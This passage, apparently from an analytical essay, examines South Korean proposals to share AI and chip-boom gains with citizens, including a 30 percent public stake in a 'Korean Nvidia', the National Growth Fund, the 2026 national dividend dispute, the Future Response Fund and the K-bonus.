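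Yoo mocked Lee's proposal as a "tax exemption for all citizens", and Lee Jun-seok called it a plan for "nationalizing Nvidia to eliminate taxes". Their criticism would be fair if the state relied on dividends alone. Nvidia's dividend yield, its annual dividend as a percentage of its share price, was only 0.03 percent in March 2025. At that rate, a 30 percent stake worth $900 billion would have earned $270 million a year, about 0.1 percent of South Korea's tax revenue of $230.9 billion. Divided equally among the population, the dividends would have been about 7,600 won per person.

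Taiwan's 6.4 percent of TSMC was worth far less, about $57 billion, but it earned at least $760 million a year at the yields The Korea Herald gives. Technology companies often pay low dividends because they put their profits into research and growth. Shareholders still gain if the share price rises, but they have to sell some shares to get the money.

A fund could do that. If a $900 billion fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year from dividends and share sales, it would distribute $36 billion, about 16 percent of South Korea's tax revenue or roughly 1 million won per resident. Lee promised a universal payment of that size in his campaign for the 2022 election. The state could make that payment or cut taxes by the same amount, but not both. Lee's long-term target of 500,000 won a month would need a fund about six times as large.

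Nvidia has since raised its dividend from one cent per share in December 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) to 25 cents, due on 23 December 2026 (NVIDIA). 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $6 Billion Dividend* (2026) puts that single payment at $6.04 billion. South Korea's tax revenue has also grown, and Slow News, a Korean news site, reported that it should pass 500 trillion won, apparently in 2027. The table repeats the calculations with these figures at the March 2025 exchange rate of about 1,457 won to the dollar.

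| | March 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Nvidia | $3 trillion | $3.35 trillion |
| Value of a 30 percent stake | $900 billion | $1 trillion |
| Dividends in a year | $270 million | $7.2 billion |
| Dividends compared with tax revenue | 0.1% | 2% |
| Dividends per resident | 7,600 won | 200,000 won |
| Payout of 4 percent in a year | $36 billion | $40 billion |
| Payout compared with tax revenue | 16% | 12% |
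| Payout per resident | 1 million won | 1.1 million won |

A payout of 4 percent is no longer far above what Nvidia returns to its shareholders. The company returned $28.1 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, mostly by buying back its own shares. A fund that sells its proportional share of a buyback still owns the same percentage of the company. At that pace, an owner of 30 percent would receive about $34 billion a year. If there were no buybacks and the fund sold 4 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 30 to about 20 percent within ten years.

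Ahn also warned that share prices swing too wildly to provide a steady income, and Nvidia's fall in the autumn of 2026 supported his warning. On 6 October the company was about to become the first worth $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). During trading on 4 December it was worth $3.30 trillion, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) reported. The shares recovered slightly to close down 7.81 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A 30 percent stake would have lost about $800 billion in those two months, cutting the yearly payout per resident from about 2 million won to 1.1 million. A fund could soften such falls by basing payments on its average value over several years, or by owning shares in many companies.

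All these figures depend on South Korea producing one of the most valuable companies in the world and still owning 30 percent of it. After the four rounds of dilution described above, the payout at the March 2025 value would be about 530,000 won per resident. If the company were worth $885 billion, as TSMC was that month, even an undiluted 30 percent stake would pay about 300,000 won. Either amount would help a poor household but fall far short of basic living costs.

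The state would probably earn more by taxing a Korean Nvidia than by owning 30 percent of it. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the three months to October 2026. A 20 percent tax on that profit would raise $15.5 billion, while 30 percent of the money it returned to shareholders would be $8.4 billion. The state could collect both, but it would get the tax without investing anything, as long as the company stayed in Korea and declared its profits there.

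## What Lee's government has done with the idea

Lee became president three months after he imagined a Korean Nvidia with 30 percent of its shares held by citizens. His government soon planned a large fund that can buy shares in AI companies. In 2026, the AI boom brought enormous profits to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two big memory chip makers. The state collected far more tax than expected, and the debate turned to how to spend that money.

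| Date | Plan or suggestion | Who pays | Who receives | What the public owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | National Growth Fund | Buyers of the fund's bonds, financial companies, savers and the state budget | Companies first, then the fund's investors | Shares held through a state bank |
| 2026 | Public participatory funds | People who buy in | The same people | Nothing, unless they buy in |
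| 2026 | Rural basic income pilot | Taxpayers | Residents of selected rural areas | Nothing |
| May 2026 | National dividend | Taxpayers, above all the chipmakers | All citizens, in a form still to be chosen | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Future Response Fund | The same taxpayers | Programmes for industry, youth, regions and education | The fund's reserves, as state money |
| November 2026 | K-bonus | The same taxpayers | All citizens | Nothing |

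### The National Growth Fund

The National Growth Fund is the closest Lee's government has come to his March 2025 idea. It is meant to invest more than 150 trillion won in AI, chips, robotics and other strategic industries over five years, three times the size of the fund his party proposed in opposition. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), half of the money comes from a fund that the state-owned Korea Development Bank manages and finances with bonds. The other half is to come from the private sector, including individual savers.

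The fund can take shares in AI companies in two ways. It can invest directly in new companies or production plants, which is close to Lee's suggestion that the public should provide the initial investment and get a solid stake. It can also put money into investment funds that choose which companies to back. The fund also pays for infrastructure such as data centres and lends to companies at about 2 percent interest. The Commission wanted it to invest more than it lends, which fits Lee's case for a public stake.

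But the plan includes no target like 30 percent and no dividend for citizens. The bank has to repay its bondholders from the earnings on its half of the fund. The public would own anything left over only through its ownership of the bank, and a later government would have to decide to distribute it.

The Financial Services Commission also sought to share the gains by opening some of the funds, called public participatory funds, to individual investors. Its *FSC Chairman holds meeting with public participatory growth fund operators* (2026) reports that in June 2026 its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, announced a second batch worth about 600 billion won for the third quarter and said that investors had shown strong demand. If that batch earned 10 percent, the profit would be 60 billion won. That would be little more than 1,000 won each if it were divided among the whole population, but it goes only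 to the people who invested.

The fund spreads losses more widely than gains. For 2026 the state put in 1 trillion won on terms that make it take losses before other investors do. If it contributes 10 billion won to a pool of 100 billion and the pool falls to 92 billion, the state loses 8 billion and everyone else loses nothing. These terms attract cautious savers, but they also mean that taxpayers who cannot afford to invest carry part of the risk. The protection is limited, though, because 1 trillion won is small compared with the roughly 30 trillion the fund is meant to supply in an average year.

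### The national dividend dispute

On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, published a long Facebook post about South Korea's strategy for the AI era. He argued that this chip boom differed from earlier ones. Demand had begun with data centres for training AI models, and AI agents, robots and national AI systems were now adding to it, each needing more memory than the last. If that continued, Korea could earn excess profits for years instead of going from boom to slump as it had before. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) gives the fullest account of this reasoning in English.

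Kim expected most of the gains to go to the chipmakers' shareholders, their key engineers and people who owned assets around Seoul. He thought this was unfair because the whole population had built the industrial base over half a century. He argued that part of the gains should go back to all citizens, and provisionally called this principle a "national dividend". He left its form open, suggesting start-up money for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, higher pensions or retraining accounts.

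Kim's model was Norway, which saved its oil revenue in a sovereign wealth fund and let society benefit from the returns. He contrasted this with South Korea's chip boom of 2021 and 2022, when he said the government spent the extra tax revenue without principles set in advance (Financial News, *Kim Yong-beom*, 2026). Copying Norway would bring back public ownership, but most of the uses Kim listed would involve spending the money instead of saving it.

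The post also left people unsure whose money Kim meant. Yoon and Jeon (2026) pointed out in *Conflicting messages on 'excess profits' sow public confusion* that he switched between "excess tax revenue" and "excess profit". Excess tax revenue is money the state has already collected beyond its budget forecast, so giving it to citizens costs the companies nothing more. Excess profits belong to the companies, so the state would need a new tax or some other way of making them pay before it could share that money.

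Investors had reason to care about the difference. On 12 May the KOSPI, Korea's main stock index, had been approaching a record 8,000 points but closed down 2.29 percent. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reported that foreign media named Kim's proposal as one of the reasons. Bloomberg later corrected its first story, which had focused on excess profits. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to Kim's proposal, because a labour dispute at Samsung was also threatening chip production.

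The presidential office quickly called the post a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion or review. The next day, Lee wrote on X that Kim had been talking about excess tax revenue, and accused some media of spreading "fake news" that he wanted to hand out company profits. In the translation of Lee's post in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), the government was already reviewing a plan to distribute the money, which contradicts his office's statement from the day before. Yoon and Jeon's version, in which Kim was only talking about reviewing such a plan, fits that statement better.

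Lee's reading of the post is more plausible. Kim wrote that a national dividend would be an empty idea without excess tax revenue, which makes no sense if he wanted to take the money from profits. But he also wrote about finding a way to share "structural excess profits" through institutions, so not everyone who misread him was acting in bad faith.

Park Su-young, the PPP's senior member on the parliamentary finance committee, said that the presidential office was moving towards socialism and wanted to hand out corporate profits to the whole public. He asked what companies would invest with if their profits went to unions and citizens. Like the charge of socialism in March 2025, this objection depends on how the state gets the money. It has force against a levy on profits, but very little if the state is spending tax that companies have already paid. Park's other point, that chip booms end,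 holds in both cases. Nobody knew when this one would end, so a government that promised a regular payment out of boom revenue might have to borrow to keep paying it.

Criticism also came from inside Lee's administration. Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at KAIST and a vice-chairman of the president's committee on regulation, said the national dividend came from a "feudal" view of companies and infringed the rights of shareholders, according to Newspim's *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"* (2026). Shareholders have a claim on a company's after-tax earnings but not on the tax itself, so this objection also does not apply to the version that Lee Jae-myung defended.

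Some in the ruling party wanted to share the windfall with a narrower group. Two weeks before Kim's post, the lawmaker Moon Geum-joo had asked for part of the gains to go to rural communities, because farmers and fishermen had borne the cost of the free trade agreements that opened foreign markets to Korean industry. This is an argument for compensation, so it would not justify payments to people who had not borne that cost.

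### What Lee said in June 2026

Lee's ministers continued to discuss what should be done with company profits. On 27 May the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, proposed discussing a "social solidarity wage" to redistribute the excess profits of large companies, specifying that he meant profits after tax. Two days later the industry minister said that chip profits should go into new investment.

Lee tried to settle the matter at a press conference on 8 June. He said that workers, investors and, through subsidies, taxpayers had all contributed to the companies' profits, but he did not say who should get what. He likened pressing companies to share profits to raising corporate tax, and wanted an international discussion first because companies might leave if Korea acted alone. He was clearer about excess tax revenue, saying the government should invest it in long-term growth rather than prioritize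 repaying its debt (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*).

In his interview with *The Economist*, published two days later, Lee favoured giving ordinary citizens "a portion of excess profits". According to Yoon and Jeon, he reasoned that industries with enormous excess profits might make it necessary to rethink taxes and distribution, and that a basic income paid out of those profits could help consumers keep spending. Hyundai's union had raised the same worry about consumption in January, over robots. The Korea Times' *Lee says Iran war makes N. Korea less likely to give up* (2026) took him to mean Samsung and SK hynix, which his office denied.

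The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because on 8 June Lee warned against acting soon and alone, and in the interview he named a long-term aim. News1 understood him as saying that it was too early to share out the wealth but that the country had to think about it. But at the press conference he would not say whether the public should get part of the profits, and in the interview he said it should. *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* (2026) took the office's clarification to mean that Lee was only repeating his position on surplus tax revenue. That is hard to accept, because he had told the media not to confuse "excess profits" with tax revenue.

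Any such plan would also have to define excess. Kang Sung-jin, an economist at Korea University, asked what the benchmark was and thought the government could not agree on a term because the concept was faulty. If a chipmaker with 400 trillion won of capital earns 100 trillion in a year, its excess profit is 60 trillion won assuming a normal return of 10 percent, but only 40 trillion assuming 15 percent. The higher rate may well be fairer in a risky industry. Excess tax revenue is easier to measure, but it depends on the forecast, so a government that underestimates its revenue will always have an excess.

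On 24 June, after the clarification, the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, told a World Economic Forum meeting in China that the government was considering a basic income funded by AI wealth. He added that Korea had a responsibility to run experiments and share the results with other countries, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

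### The Future Response Fund and the rural pilot

On 13 July 2026, Lee announced a Future Response Fund that would take the extra tax revenue from the chip boom and concentrate it on "the future, youth, regions and education". He said this would raise the economy's growth potential and return the benefits to all citizens, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2026). He had indirect benefits in mind, such as better schools and new industries outside Seoul, and the four areas did not include a dividend.

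The fund is to spend 38.97 trillion won in 2027 and keep reserves of about 129 trillion. The reserves alone would have paid for Lee's 2021 pledge, including the extra money for young adults, for about two years. If the government divided them equally, each resident would get a single payment of roughly 2.5 million won. If it followed Norway, kept the money invested and paid out 4 percent a year, each resident would get about 100,000 won a year. This small payment could continue after the chip boom ended, and the state would have bought the shares with tax money, without a dispute over who had to give them up.

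The government does pay a basic income in some rural areas, where a pilot gives residents 150,000 won a month out of taxes. That is 1.8 million won a year, nearly twice the universal payment Lee promised in 2021 and a little less than a third of his long-term target. The pilot can test effects such as whether residents spend the money in local shops and whether others move in to get it, but not Lee's new claim that AI can fund a basic income. Paying everyone in the country 150,000 won a month would cost about 94 trillion won a year, more than a tenth of the record 820.9 trillion won budget the government proposed for 2027.

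In September Yoo Jong-sung, a supporter of basic income, complained that the basic society was lagging behind the government's investment in AI. The record so far supports Yoo's complaint, with 150 trillion won planned for strategic industries and only a pilot for basic income. On 2 September, the day after the budget proposal, Lee had explained why he was putting growth first. He said that pursuing growth and more welfare together would be ideal but was unrealistic for now, and that weak growth would itself make inequality worse, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says now is time to expand economic pie, rather than welfare* (2026). He had also put growth first before the 2025 election. Putting growth first is defensible, since there has to be something to share, but people can share in the gains later only if the state secures a claim on them now, through equity or taxes.

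### Access to AI

The government has made more progress in giving people AI than in giving them income from it. It has described access to AI as a basic right, and in San Francisco in July Lee used the name "AI basic society" for a society in which small businesses and vulnerable people are not left behind (임, *李대통령 "한국은 글로벌 AI 허브…새로운 AI 혜택 분배모델 고민*, 2026). The main project is "AI for All", a Korean AI service for the whole population. Kim Yong-beom said in July that it would be free, and that the state would carry the early risk and withdraw once the market could function without it (ETNews, *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장"*, 2026).

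By 1 December, two weeks before the planned launch, Lee had changed his mind about the price. He told his cabinet that people undervalue free things and should pay something, even if they got it back. 최 (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, expected the government to consider refunds in local currency. Lee also suggested giving citizens coupons and letting AI companies compete for them, because a company with a guaranteed subsidy has no reason to try hard. A full refund would keep the service free in effect, but might exclude anyone who could not pay upfront. Such a scheme would still be a step back from the free "Korean version of ChatGPT" of his election campaign.

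At the same meeting Lee proposed a "data dividend". The more people use a Korean AI service, the more data its developers have to improve it, so he thought users should get something in return. The dividend would pay people for contributing data rather than for owning shares. Heavy users would therefore get the most and people who never use the service would get nothing, whereas the basic society is meant to cover everyone.

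### The K-bonus

Kim Min-seok, the former prime minister who now led the Democratic Party, revived the idea of a national dividend on 30 November. He wrote on X that, with real incomes falling, it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a national dividend or "K-bonus". Edaily's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026) noted that this closely resembled the idea that had got Kim Yong-beom, by then the former policy chief, into trouble in May.

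The boom was not reaching most households. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) reports that household income after inflation fell 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, and that retail sales dropped 4.2 percent in October. The party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said that two large conglomerates accounted for most of the growth in tax revenue and the money was not flowing down to ordinary people.

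The PPP's leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, answered the same day that people needed jobs, not dividends. Employment figures give him some support. In October, 139,000 more people were in work than a year earlier, but growth was slower than in 2025, and youth employment had fallen for 49 months in a row. That decline began in 2022, too early for AI to have caused it, so it does not confirm Lee's prediction that AI will shrink the role of work. But if the prediction comes true, calling for jobs will not be enough. Jobs and dividends are also compatible, because households with more to spend create work in shops and restaurants.

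Yoo Seung-min, who had mocked the K-Nvidia proposal, asked where the money for the K-bonus would come from and called it irresponsible to raise the idea two days before the legal deadline for the 2027 budget. Kim Min-seok retreated within a day, saying he was only collecting good ideas and had not settled on one method (강, *김민석은 'K-보너스', 이재명은 '데이터 배당'*, 2026). On 3 December he defended the principle again, pointing to what citizens had contributed to the chip industry (Insight, *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박*, 2026). Lee did not back the K-bonus at the cabinet meeting of 1 December, and reports of the meeting mention no reply from him to it.

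Kwon thought the government could find the money in the Future Response Fund. It can change about 20 percent of the fund's spending at its own discretion, which in 2027 would be about 7.8 trillion won, or 150,000 won per person, the same amount a resident of the rural pilot gets every month. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute replied that the 20 percent rule covers only programmes the fund already has. The government would need a supplementary budget and the National Assembly's consent for a new payment, even if it used the reserves.

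The PPP's spokesperson Park Choong-kwon called the K-bonus "a bill sent to future generations" and warned that it would push up prices just after the central bank had raised its interest rate to 3.25 percent. A payment of 7.8 trillion won is less than 1 percent of the proposed budget, so its effect on prices would probably be small. His point about future generations is stronger, because even if the tax is already in the treasury and the government doesn't have to borrow, money that people spend now cannot go into shares or schools. On 1 December the law to create the Future Response Fund had not yet passed. 이 (2026) reported in *'K보너스' 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* that if it did pass, the reserves could in theory pay for a supplementary budget in early 2027.
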